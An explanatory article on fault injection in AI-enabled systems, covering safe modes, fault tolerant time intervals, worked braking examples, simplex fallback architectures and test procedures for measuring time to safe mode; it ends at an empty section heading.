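# Fault injection and time to safe mode in AI-enabled systems

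## What faults, safe modes and fault injection are

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a system to observe how the rest of the system responds. Engineers have used it on computers for decades. They now also use it on AI-enabled systems, which are vehicles, robots, online services and software agents that contain at least one learned model, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. They want to find out whether the system fails safely, and how quickly.

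An engineer testing an automated car on a closed track might freeze the feed from its front camera while the car is driving at 50 km/h, so that the driving software keeps receiving the last good image instead of new ones. A clock starts when the first stale image arrives. If the software detects the problem after 0.5 seconds and the car then takes 3 seconds to brake to a safe standstill, the detection time is 0.5 seconds, the reaction time is 3 seconds, and the time to safe mode is 3.5 seconds. The car covers almost 14 metres every second before it starts to brake, so it has a deadline, called the fault tolerant time interval, after which a hazardous event becomes possible if no safety mechanism acts.

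### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses the definitions from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

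In the frozen camera, the chain might start with a firmware bug that has no effect until a memory buffer fills up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant in this condition and active once it produces an error. The buffer fills, and the camera begins to repeat its last image. The repeated image is an error, because it shows a pedestrian on the kerb who has since stepped into the road. The camera no longer delivers current images, so it has failed. Its failure is an external fault for the neural network that reads the images, and it causes a further error, a wrong position for the pedestrian. If the car relies on that position and does not brake, the car has failed too.

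Many errors never cause a failure. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may locate the pedestrian correctly and override the camera. Or the car may be waiting at a red light and not need the image.

An engineer who deliberately freezes the feed skips the firmware bug and starts the chain at the stale image. The test then represents any cause with the same effect, such as a bug or an overheated chip, but it doesn't measure how often those causes occur.

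### Safe modes and degraded service

A safe mode is a predefined condition, either restricted operation or a full stop, that designers intend to be safe while a fault is still present. Many standards call it a "safe state". *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from cars: a successful handover to the driver in a partly automated car, and a stop in a safe location. For automated vehicles, the usual term is "minimal risk condition", and the manoeuvre used to reach it is the "minimal risk manoeuvre".

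Some risk remains after a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what happens next, rates the risk of a car on the hard shoulder as slightly above the accepted threshold. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

A fail-safe system has a safe state, such as being stopped or shut down, that it enters after a fault. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft in mid-flight, has no safe state, so it must keep working, perhaps at reduced capability. The label depends on the level of the system considered. In an example from Abella and colleagues, one microcontroller in a car's braking system fails, but redundant units vote on the right command and the brakes still work. If such faults happen too often, the car can limit its speed.

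That speed limit is an example of graceful degradation, in which a system loses capability in planned steps instead of all at once or without notice. The steps can range from slightly slower service, through emergency service, to a safe shutdown.

### Spacecraft safing

Safe modes are most fully developed in spacecraft, because nobody can reach them for repairs and a command from Earth may take minutes or hours to arrive. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of design practice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, draws on the Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini missions. It calls the general response to a serious fault "safing". The spacecraft ends its stored command sequence and switches off all non-essential loads, including its instruments. It then turns to an orientation in which it can receive commands and send engineering data. If these aims conflict, protecting the hardware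 comes first, then the uplink from Earth, then the downlink.

The spacecraft must be able to stay in this condition for at least two weeks, which gives controllers time to diagnose the fault. It does not resume the interrupted sequence by itself.

Critical events are an exception. A spacecraft that stopped its engine burn during orbit insertion could fail to enter orbit around the planet it was sent to study. During such an event, fault protection has to put completing the manoeuvre ahead of the spacecraft's safety. The spacecraft is therefore fail-operational for those few hours, although it is fail-safe for most of its life.

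NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) treats safing as a change of goals, in which the spacecraft gives up some goals to preserve its most important assets. Designers must state which classes of failure lead to safing and show that the response copes with a loss of power or attitude control from any cause, including unforeseen ones. The fault that triggers safe mode must also not compromise safe mode itself. Likewise, a car that pulls over because its camera has frozen cannot depend on that camera to find the hard shoulder.

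A system can also enter safe mode when no fault requires it, which is called a false trip. Under the 1995 practice, a false trip outside critical events must pose no hazard to the spacecraft. Where a false trip would have severe effects, such as the loss of the downlink, two independent detections must agree before the response begins. False trips are a harder problem for road vehicles because stopping can itself be dangerous. A hazard analysis in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists "spurious safety stopping" among the hazards of a lost camera image and mentions the middle of a traffic junction as a bad place to stop.

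### From hardware faults to chaos engineering

Waiting for natural faults is a slow way to test how a system handles them, because a safety-critical computer may run for years between failures. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) points out that engineers also struggle to identify the cause of a natural failure or recreate its conditions in a large system, because a crash is destructive and the error behind it may have gone unnoticed for a long time.

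Most early experimenters imitated physical faults, the kind that come from wear or outside disturbance. They forced wrong signals onto the pins of a chip or exposed it to radiation. Software-implemented fault injection later produced similar effects without special equipment, by having a program overwrite a memory cell or a processor register while the system runs. By the late 1990s a few researchers were also trying to imitate programming mistakes. They asked whether a corrupted memory cell produces the same symptoms as a bug, and doubts about the method's realism have persisted since.

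Netflix moved fault injection from the laboratory to live service. Its Chaos Monkey program randomly picks virtual machines that are serving customers and shuts them down, but only in working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) cites Netflix's post "Chaos monkey released into the wild", dated 30 July 2012. In later, larger exercises called "Chaos Kong", engineers act as though an entire Amazon cloud region had gone offline and redirect its traffic elsewhere.

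Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, gave the practice its definition: experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. They set out four principles:

- State a hypothesis about the system's normal, steady behaviour.
- Vary events that happen in the real world.
- Run the experiment in production.
- Automate it so that it runs continuously.

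The worked example tests the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers make that service fail for a small group of users and leave a control group alone. Films should then start from the beginning for the first group, which is graceful degradation. Both groups should still start about the same number of videos per second, and a difference between them reveals a weakness.

Two years later, *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) described a platform that generates and runs such experiments automatically. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) adds a fifth principle, that side effects should be as small as possible. This principle limits how far the approach can be used on physical machines, since a failed experiment on a moving car can hurt someone. Unlike time to safe mode, Netflix's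 measure of video starts per second indicates whether customers lost service, but not how long the fallback took to engage.

### Where a fault can enter an AI-enabled system

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories. They divide an AI system into six layers, running from the service that users see, through the model and its supporting software, down to the computing infrastructure. Vehicles and agents add sensors, tools and people. In practice a tester can break such a system in seven places:

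| Injection point | Example of an injected fault |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Cut the power to a processor, or corrupt a result inside it |
| Model weights | Flip one bit in a number that the network learned in training |
| Sensor inputs | Freeze, blur or black out the camera image |
| Software timing | Hold back a process so that its output arrives late |
| Network links | Drop, delay or freeze messages from other machines |
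| Tools | Make a database that a software agent queries return an error or a wrong record |
| Human operators | Have the safety driver respond late, or not at all |

Sensor inputs are among the easiest places to inject faults. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), the test program takes the image from the simulated camera at every step of a driving simulation, alters it, and passes it to the trained driving model. The experimenters ran every journey first with unaltered images, a step engineers call a golden run, and then again with the failure in place.

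Possenti and colleagues offer a larger toolkit, with 94 routines for corrupting camera, lidar and radar data. It labels every corrupted frame, so a tester can measure how long a detector takes to detect each kind of fault. However, it can't measure time to safe mode, because it works on recorded drives, in which the vehicle can't respond to the fault. Its makers have not calibrated the severity levels against sensors with real damage, and they advise against reading the results as quantitative safety figures.

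Timing faults delay data without changing it. One of the toolkit's routines delivers each camera frame one to eight frames late, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 11 metres during the longest delay.

The timing of a fault injected into a network link can decide the test result. *LAST-V2X* (2026) covers cars that receive radio messages from traffic lights. A frozen message keeps showing whatever it showed when the freeze began. To make a light appear stuck at green, the tester has to start the freeze before the light turns amber, for example three seconds earlier. If the freeze starts as the light turns red, the message stays on amber and the car typically stops safely. A tester could mistake that stop for proof that the car handles frozen messages.

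Human operators belong on the list because many safe modes depend on them. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) examines openpilot, a driver-assistance program that alerts the driver when something is wrong. The driver has only the time between the first alert and the hazard to regain control, so a driver who reacts slowly can fail to do so even when the alert is fast.

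### Why learned components make the test harder

Conventional software often reveals a fault by crashing or by producing a value that a simple range check rejects. A neural network, however, will usually turn any input of the right size into an output of the right form. If the image of a road freezes, the network still finds cars and pedestrians in it. A language model's wrong output may be a fluent paragraph, and Yu and colleagues count semantically incorrect text as a failure even when the service stays up.

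A silent failure is a wrong but plausible output that raises no error signal. Avižienis and colleagues instead use the term only for a service that delivers nothing at all, and call the wrong but plausible kind an "unsignaled failure". Missing output is much easier to detect than a plausible error, because a timer is enough.

Faults that produce plausible data need checks suited to them. A monitor that checks only whether images are arriving, or only whether they are sharp, will miss a frozen camera feed. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order for faults of this type. Other faults require a comparison between sensors. If a camera has slipped slightly in its mounting, the camera and lidar each appear healthy on their own, and the fault shows only as a disagreement between them. Without a suitable check, the system never registers the fault, so there is no detection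 time to record.

Learned models also make mistakes when no component is faulty, so a single missed pedestrian after an injection does not prove that the injected fault caused the error. Golden runs therefore matter more here than in tests of conventional software.

Some of those mistakes come from inputs that the model cannot handle, and safety engineers treat them separately from component faults. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or crashed firmware. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera-based detector in thick fog. The two categories can overlap. A cracked lens is a component fault, but it may do harm only when damp weather lets moisture condense inside it. Some researchers also use the word "fault" more broadly. Possenti and colleagues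 deliberately apply it to fog and rain, and Yu and colleagues include poor training data.

The distinction affects how response time is measured. When a camera freezes, timing can start at the first stale frame, but real fog may thicken over several minutes with no clear starting point. A tester who adds artificial fog to a recording can choose the frame in which it begins, but a response time measured from that abrupt onset is a poor guide to how soon the car would stop in real fog.

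## The deadline a system must beat to reach safe mode

A time to safe mode means little without a deadline to compare it with. The car with the frozen camera needed 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and covered about 28 metres in that time. That delay is harmless on an empty test track, but the car would hit a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead.

### Detection, reaction and the fault tolerant time interval

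For road vehicles, the deadline is the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which defines the interval as a minimum time. The deadline therefore depends on the worst situation in which the fault could occur rather than a typical one.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out the condition that a design has to meet. The system must detect the fault, confirm that it is real, and then enter its safe state, all before the interval runs out:

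detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

The standard calls the sum on the left the fault handling time interval.

Confirming a fault can take up much of the detection time. A monitor that declares a camera frozen after two identical images is fast but may trip falsely. Waiting for four repeated images at ten images a second makes false trips rarer but increases detection time to about 0.4 seconds.

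Detection time also depends on how often a check runs. A Texas Instruments (2023) safety manual for a family of microcontrollers distinguishes between checks that are always on and checks that the software runs periodically. It defines the detection interval as the longest time a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault. A fault that appears just after a periodic check stays hidden until the next one, so running a check every 100 milliseconds can delay detection by up to 100 milliseconds.

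Delays also build up when many components share a function, because each one adds latency. Moving the work to one central computer shortens the chain of components but makes that computer a single point of failure.

The same intervals can describe systems that pose no physical danger. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts them to connected devices by replacing the hazardous event with a system failure. The response then has to bring the system to an agreed, controlled state before the customer loses the service.

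Engineers can apply the inequality only if they agree on what counts as a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines it as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk, and notes that a draft of ISO 21448 treated the safe state and the minimal risk condition as the same. The two can differ, as with the car on the hard shoulder whose remaining risk was slightly above the accepted threshold.

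### Emergency operation

A car at motorway speed cannot reach a safe state by switching itself off. ISO 26262 therefore allows the reaction interval, and with it the fault handling time, to end while the car is still moving, once it enters emergency operation. In this temporary mode, a backup keeps the car safe until it reaches the safe state.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) describes a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car with its own sensors and computers. Small programs spread across the control units decide which channel controls the car. If one unit reports a failure or stops sending signals, the others deactivate its channel and activate the backup.

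The system has 200 milliseconds to activate a working backup, and the same limit applies to the requirement to decelerate after the switch. At 25 m/s, the car travels 5 metres in that time. The system also asks the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond within a set time, it carries out an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down.

Some of the safety goals for this system have a fault tolerant time interval of zero. For example, the system must never switch itself off by mistake, or leave its planned path in normal operation and cause a collision. No detector is fast enough to meet a deadline of zero, so designers have to prevent these failures.

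Time in emergency operation needs its own limit, because a second failure could leave the car with no working channel. The BMW backup also meets a lower integrity level than the main channel, which Schmid and colleagues justify by the reduced risk once the car slows down. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) studies how limiting the time spent in a degraded state affects the reliability of the whole system, and estimates how long a system will run on average after entering that state before it fails completely. A longer limit gives the car more chance to find a good place to stop, but also more time for a second fault to occur.

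A figure of 200 milliseconds for such a car therefore measures only the handover to the backup. If the safe mode is a standstill, the time to safe mode is several seconds longer.

### A worked braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and its perception freezes at a moment when the next 100 metres of road are known to be clear. The backup can brake at 5 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

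25² ÷ (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres

This leaves 37.5 metres, which the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Detecting the fault and switching to the backup must together take no longer than that.

| Speed | Detection | Switching | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | 15 m | 62.5 m | 77.5 m | Stops with 22.5 m to spare |
| 25 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.2 s | 55 m | 62.5 m | 117.5 m | Overruns by 17.5 m |
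| 20 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.2 s | 44 m | 40 m | 84 m | Stops with 16 m to spare |

In the second row, the frozen picture looks plausible and the monitor needs 2 seconds to detect the fault. The brakes and the backup are unchanged, but the car is still moving at about 13 m/s (48 km/h) when it reaches the end of the clear road.

At 20 m/s the time budget doubles to 3 seconds, and the slow detector becomes good enough. For a clear distance *d*, a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the budget is:

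*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

Driving more slowly lengthens the budget because the car needs less of the clear road for braking and takes longer to cover the rest. A wet surface shortens the budget because the car can't brake as hard. If the car at 25 m/s can brake at only 4 m/s², its budget falls from 1.5 seconds to less than 0.9, and at 3 m/s² it cannot stop within 100 metres even if it detects the fault instantly.

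The example also shows that the ISO inequality depends on how engineers define the hazardous event. Braking must start within 1.5 seconds for the car to stop before the end of the clear road. But if the hazardous event is the car's arrival at that point, the fault tolerant time interval is 4 seconds, the time the car takes to get there when no safety mechanism acts. A backup that starts braking after 3 seconds would meet this deadline, and the car would still overrun. The car in the first row of the table takes 5.6 seconds to stop, longer than the interval, but is safe because braking delays its arrival. Engineers can get the 1.5-second deadline from the inequality by treating the loss of the ability to stop in time as the start of the hazardous event.

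### Process safety time in industry

Chemical plants have a similar deadline, called process safety time. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, gives the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Process safety time is the time between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. EEMUA's short glossary entry, *Process Safety Time*, adds that the response should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

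Some safety systems have no redundancy and either run continuously or are called on often. For these, IEC 61508 requires automatic self-tests that find a fault early enough for the plant to reach a safe state before a hazardous event can occur.

Much of the process safety time may pass before a safety system can respond. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee responsible for IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, gave an example in a January 2025 episode of the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast. A pump that supplies coolant to a chemical reactor fails, which starts the process safety time. The coolant keeps flowing briefly, the reactor then warms up through its normal operating range, and the heat takes more time to reach the temperature sensor inside its protective sleeve. The safety system can act only once the sensor reading passes the trip point, which may be minutes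 after the pump failed.

Marszal said the committee planned to replace process safety time in this requirement with "maximum equipment response time", which covers only the period from the trip point to the explosion. The complete set of IEC 61511 standards that the IEC (2026) issued in February still contained the 2016 edition of the main part.

A frozen but plausible camera image creates a similar dead time.

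Engineers must then divide the total time among the components. In Marszal's default specification, a safety function has 10 seconds to act, with one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Valves get the largest share because they close at roughly one inch per second. A 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds, so engineers must check that the process allows that much time before they grant an exception.

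Many engineers also require the response to take less than half of the process safety time, which leaves a margin for equipment that slows down as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this rule somewhat arbitrary. Over ten years, it allows for a response that becomes 7% slower each year, compounded. Dearden considers this far too much for a clean electrical switch and suggests 0.5% a year for parts with no expected slowdown. Equipment prone to fouling may need the full 7%, or a figure based on tests.

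### NASA's fault-management metrics

Spacecraft engineers treat handling a failure as a race between its effects and the actions meant to contain them. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues call the deadline for those actions the "time to criticality". Electrical failures can disable a spacecraft within milliseconds, while a thermal problem may take hours, days or weeks. Detection, diagnosis, the decision and the response all count against the deadline.

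Neither the deadline nor the response time is a fixed number, so Johnson and colleagues express the result as a probability that the response finishes first. They multiply it by the probabilities that the earlier steps succeed. Their example is an imaginary planetary probe with a watchdog timer, a device that reboots the computer and puts the probe into safe mode if the software stops sending regular signals. The figures are illustrative:

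| Step | Cruise | Orbit insertion |
|---|---|---|
| The timer is able to detect this kind of failure | 99% | 99% |
| It does detect the failure | 99.9% | 95% |
| Diagnosis and decision are correct | 100% | 100% |
| The response works in time | 95% | 0% |
| Whole chain succeeds | 94% | 0% |

The probe responds by rebooting in both columns. It has plenty of time to do this during the cruise to the planet, but during orbit insertion it loses control before the reboot finishes, and the mission fails every time.

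The watchdog response still scores an average of 90.4% across all phases of the mission, even though it never works during orbit insertion, because that phase is short and a computer failure during it is unlikely. An average time to safe mode can be misleading in the same way if most of the tests take place in easy conditions.

The metrics count false trips as harmful. A more sensitive detection threshold catches more real failures but also triggers more responses to failures that do not exist, which can lose scientific data or even the mission. Johnson and colleagues add these false trips to the analysis as failure scenarios that would not exist without the fault protection.

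According to NASA's software engineering handbook, engineers cannot always detect or isolate a catastrophic fault in time, and recovery may be impossible even when they do.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture builds the deadline into the control of the system. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network, with a simpler fallback that engineers trust. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe how the parts work together at each time step:

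1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor, which engineers have also verified, works out where that action would take the system by the next time step.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the monitor rejects the action and the fallback takes control.

The monitor switches to the fallback before the system reaches a dangerous state, while the fallback can still recover. Engineers must therefore first work out the set of states from which recovery is certain, which Phan and colleagues call the recoverable region.

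The formula from the car example also gives the region for a small rover whose fallback is to brake. The simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety gap of 0.2 metres and 1 centimetre for blind spots between sensors, at full speed the fallback must take over if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. At lower speeds the rover can get closer.

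A real monitor checks the system at intervals, and the vehicle keeps moving between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, include this delay in their proofs for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one of their cases, two drones approach each other head-on and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The switch must happen while the distance between them is still greater than:

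*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

Here *D* is the required separation, *V* is the maximum speed of each drone, *τ* is the longest time between checks and *A* is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *D*. With a separation of 10 metres, a top speed of 15 m/s and an acceleration of 5 m/s², a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must switch before the gap shrinks to 73 metres. If it checks every 0.5 seconds, the limit rises to 85 metres. A slower monitor can be just as safe, but it has to interrupt the advanced controller earlier.

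The proof makes no assumptions about how the advanced controller chooses its actions. It requires the system to start in a safe state, stay safe between checks, and hand over control only in states from which the fallback can keep it safe. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain a neural network without proving that the new version is safe, as long as the system's speed and other physical limits stay within the proof's assumptions.

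However, the guarantee depends on accurate information about the system's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state, and they warn that reconstructing missing parts of it is prone to error. If a frozen camera feeds both the monitor and the driving network, the monitor may calculate that 100 metres of road are clear when a lorry is 20 metres away. To protect against bad perception as well as a learned controller's bad actions, Simplex needs a monitor with an independent source of information.

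### Handing control back to the neural network

In the original simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced controller by hand. The neural simplex design of Phan and colleagues retrains the network while the fallback is in control and returns control automatically.

While the fallback drives, the network keeps outputting actions, but they have no effect on the vehicle. The system simulates what each action would have done. It gives the network a large penalty for any action that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable region, and scores all other actions on performance.

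The penalties matter because a network that trains behind a safety filter may get no training data on the consequences of its mistakes. Phan and colleagues compared training with penalties to training in which the fallback's safe actions replaced the unsafe ones in the data. They used a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. The network trained on the substituted safe actions produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties produced none.

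Control returns to the network only when the system is well inside the recoverable region. The rover needs at least 0.81 metres of free space, about twice the distance that triggers the fallback at full speed. Without the gap between these two distances, control could flip back and forth at the boundary. For other systems, the monitor simulates the network's behaviour for several steps and returns control if it would not trigger another switch to the fallback.

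The rover's fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys, and the network was retrained during those episodes. In tests of 1,000 journeys without a fallback, retraining reduced the number in which the network attempted an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar ground.

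In a second case study, a simulated artificial pancreas, stopping may not be enough. The fallback can only turn off the insulin pump, and it cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. That insulin remains a danger even though the pump stops at once. The monitor therefore has to predict whether blood sugar would fall too low even with the pump off, and switch to the fallback while turning off the pump can still prevent this.

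### Why the deadline is hard to set

The value on the right-hand side of the inequality is often unavailable. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019) point out in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* that ISO 26262 instructs engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. In the braking example, the deadline for the same car on the same road was either 4 seconds or 1.5 seconds, depending on which moment counted as the hazardous event.

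Jones and colleagues identify this choice as the main weakness in current practice. Engineers can record exactly when they inject a fault, but have relied on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Jones and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the danger of a collision. It accounts for distance to other road users, relative speed and acceleration, traffic, visibility and road condition.

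Their method has four steps:

1. List the relevant combinations of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and possible harm, such as a side collision.
2. Choose a threshold score for each combination.
3. Inject the fault and measure the time until the score passes the threshold.
4. Take the shortest time found for each hazard as its fault tolerant time interval.

Jones and colleagues demonstrated the measurement with dashcam recordings and simulations. The measurement makes results easier to reproduce, because two engineers with the same data and the same threshold will get the same time. However, people must still use judgement to choose the threshold beforehand. The shortest time in a set of tests may also be longer than the true minimum if the tests leave out the worst situation.

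Learned perception also makes it uncertain when to start counting toward the deadline. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracking program keeps the stopped vehicle on record when the neural network misses it in a few images, but drops it after nine misses in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. If the camera delivered ten images a second, the deadline would be 1.4 seconds from the first miss, or 0.5 seconds from when the tracker drops the vehicle. A single missed detection would not be a hazardous event, because the tracker would still have the vehicle on record.

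*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods for planning backup manoeuvres, finds that most rely on idealised assumptions about fault detection, actuators and communication. In the braking example, a plan that assumed instant detection would let the car drive at up to 31 m/s with 100 metres of clear road. Including 2.2 seconds for detection and switching lowers the limit to about 22 m/s.

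### Remote driving and the missing fallback

A deadline is useful only if the vehicle has a safe response available. It may not have one when a remote operator is driving an automated car through a situation the car cannot handle itself, such as a construction site. If the radio connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own driving system was not designed to work there.

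In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue against braking in a straight line. They cite earlier simulations in which a human driver followed a remotely driven car on an urban road. The probability of a rear-end collision was high, even when the remotely driven car braked no harder than a human driver would. Stopping quickly to avoid an obstacle can therefore create a new hazard behind the car.

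Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on board the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator or the connection. The car's ordinary driving system might be unable to steer a route through a construction site, but the dedicated system would only have to bring the car to an acceptable stop there. If it could not, the operator would not be allowed to drive the car into the site.

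The rule resembles simplex but applies to places and conditions instead of individual actions. It keeps the vehicle where its fallback can still recover. Engineers then have to show that the onboard system can respond safely when the mobile connection fails, instead of guaranteeing the connection itself, which depends on masts and network traffic outside their control.

This limits the usefulness of remote operators, because companies often want them for the places that automated cars cannot handle. The dedicated system would have to handle some of the same difficult conditions that led designers to exclude those places. The vehicle also has to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, for example because rain is getting heavier. If neither the monitoring system nor the operator detects this, the car may continue without a reliable fallback, and the problem will stay hidden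 until the connection drops.

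## How to measure time to safe mode and compare systems

Once engineers have set a deadline, they need to know how often the system meets it. One timed run can't answer that, because the same fault may lead to a quick stop on one run and a collision on the next. A test team therefore repeats the run many times under rules that it writes down beforehand:

1. List the faults, with the severity and duration of each and how often the team expects it in service.
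2. Fix the operating situation, such as speed, clear distance, traffic and weather.
3. Define safe mode by conditions that instruments can observe, and state how long those conditions must hold.
4. Synchronise the clocks of all recorders.
5. Inject each fault at random moments in one set of runs and at the most dangerous moments in another.
6. Log detection, switching and arrival in safe mode separately, along with any collision or other harm.
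7. Decide how many runs to make and how long to watch each one.

### Choosing the faults and the situation

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. Its tests corrupt a simulated vehicle's high-level commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint. The frozen camera fault can be specified in the same way. The front image freezes completely for 10 seconds, starting when the vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s with 100 metres of clear road, and the expected hazard is a collision with a stationary lorry. The team then knows before the test which harm to record.

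The number of possible tests grows quickly. *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* (2024) describes a fault by its value, injection time, duration and location, and varies the value and injection time because they have the most possible settings. Testing 20 values at each of 50 injection times in ten driving scenarios would require 10,000 runs.

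Teams can shorten the list by grouping faults that have the same detectable effect. On a satellite, a stuck thruster valve and debris in a propellant line can both make the craft turn too slowly, and one check on the rotation rate detects either. Johnson and colleagues report that engineers on NASA's Space Launch System rocket identified over 16,000 failure modes. The engineers reduced these to about 1,300 scenarios that could cause the loss of the mission, and then to over 100 cases for analysis. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the faults in it, so the team still has to estimate how common each fault is.

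Two systems should be compared using the same faults, situations and workload, because what a computer is doing when a fault strikes affects the outcome. Some learned components, including most language models, complicate the comparison because they choose their outputs partly at random. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but 300 runs with the same seed and route may be identical and so provide no more data than one run.

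### Starting and stopping the clock

Time to safe mode starts when the fault takes effect, which may be after the test program injects it. If the software overwrites a corrupted memory cell before reading it, the fault never takes effect, and the team should count that run separately instead of as a safe response.

For a car that must stop, the conditions for safe mode might be a speed below 0.1 m/s, brakes applied and all four wheels inside the lane, all held continuously for two seconds. The two-second hold rules out a car that halts and then creeps forward. The car counts as having reached safe mode at the start of those two seconds, so the hold adds nothing to the measured time. For a software agent, the conditions might be that it has made no further tool calls and has left no transaction half finished.

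The team should check these conditions with its own instruments, because a faulty system may report a safe mode it has not reached. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) checks detection in a similar way, by comparing what a supervisor program on an automated Renault Mégane detected in real time with what actually happened, as reconstructed afterwards from the car's recordings.

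In one of these experiments, a constant steering command slowly pushed the car off its planned path. The supervisor triggered emergency braking once the car exceeded its safety tolerance, and the car came to a stop 1.25 seconds after detection. That figure excludes the time the car spent drifting before detection. When a fault develops gradually, measuring from detection can leave out most of the time to safe mode.

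Clock errors matter most for short intervals. If the brake controller's clock is 80 milliseconds behind the camera computer's, a handover that takes 200 milliseconds would appear to take 120. The same error would hardly affect a stopping time of several seconds. Testers can measure the error that remains after synchronisation by sending the same electrical pulse to every recorder at the start and end of each run and comparing the recorded times.

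For the car in the first row of the earlier braking table, the log would look like this:

| Event | Time since the fault took effect |
|---|---|
| First stale image arrives | 0 s |
| Monitor detects the fault | 0.4 s |
| Backup takes over and starts braking | 0.6 s |
| Car comes to a standstill | 5.6 s |
| Two-second hold ends | 7.6 s |

The time to safe mode is 5.6 seconds, of which braking takes 5. An instant monitor would shorten the total by only 7%, but it would cut the stopping distance by 10 metres, because the car travels at full speed until braking starts. A log that records only the total isn't enough to calculate these effects.

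### Random and worst-case moments

Injecting faults at random times keeps the injections from accidentally lining up with the system's own schedule. A monitor that checks for faults every 100 milliseconds takes 50 milliseconds on average to detect a fault that begins at a random moment. If the test program injects every fault just before a check, the measured detection time will be close to zero.

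Random injections rarely land in short dangerous periods. If a ten-minute journey has one critical period of two seconds, 300 random injections will hit it about once. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* therefore places its faults near checkpoints, at the edges of restricted zones and at points where the mission has little time or other budget to spare. This tests whether the monitor detects the problem while the vehicle can still recover.

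The team should report the two sets of runs separately. The random set estimates how the system would behave in service, provided the faults are representative. The worst-case set tests whether the system can meet the deadline under unfavorable conditions.

### Runs that never reach safe mode

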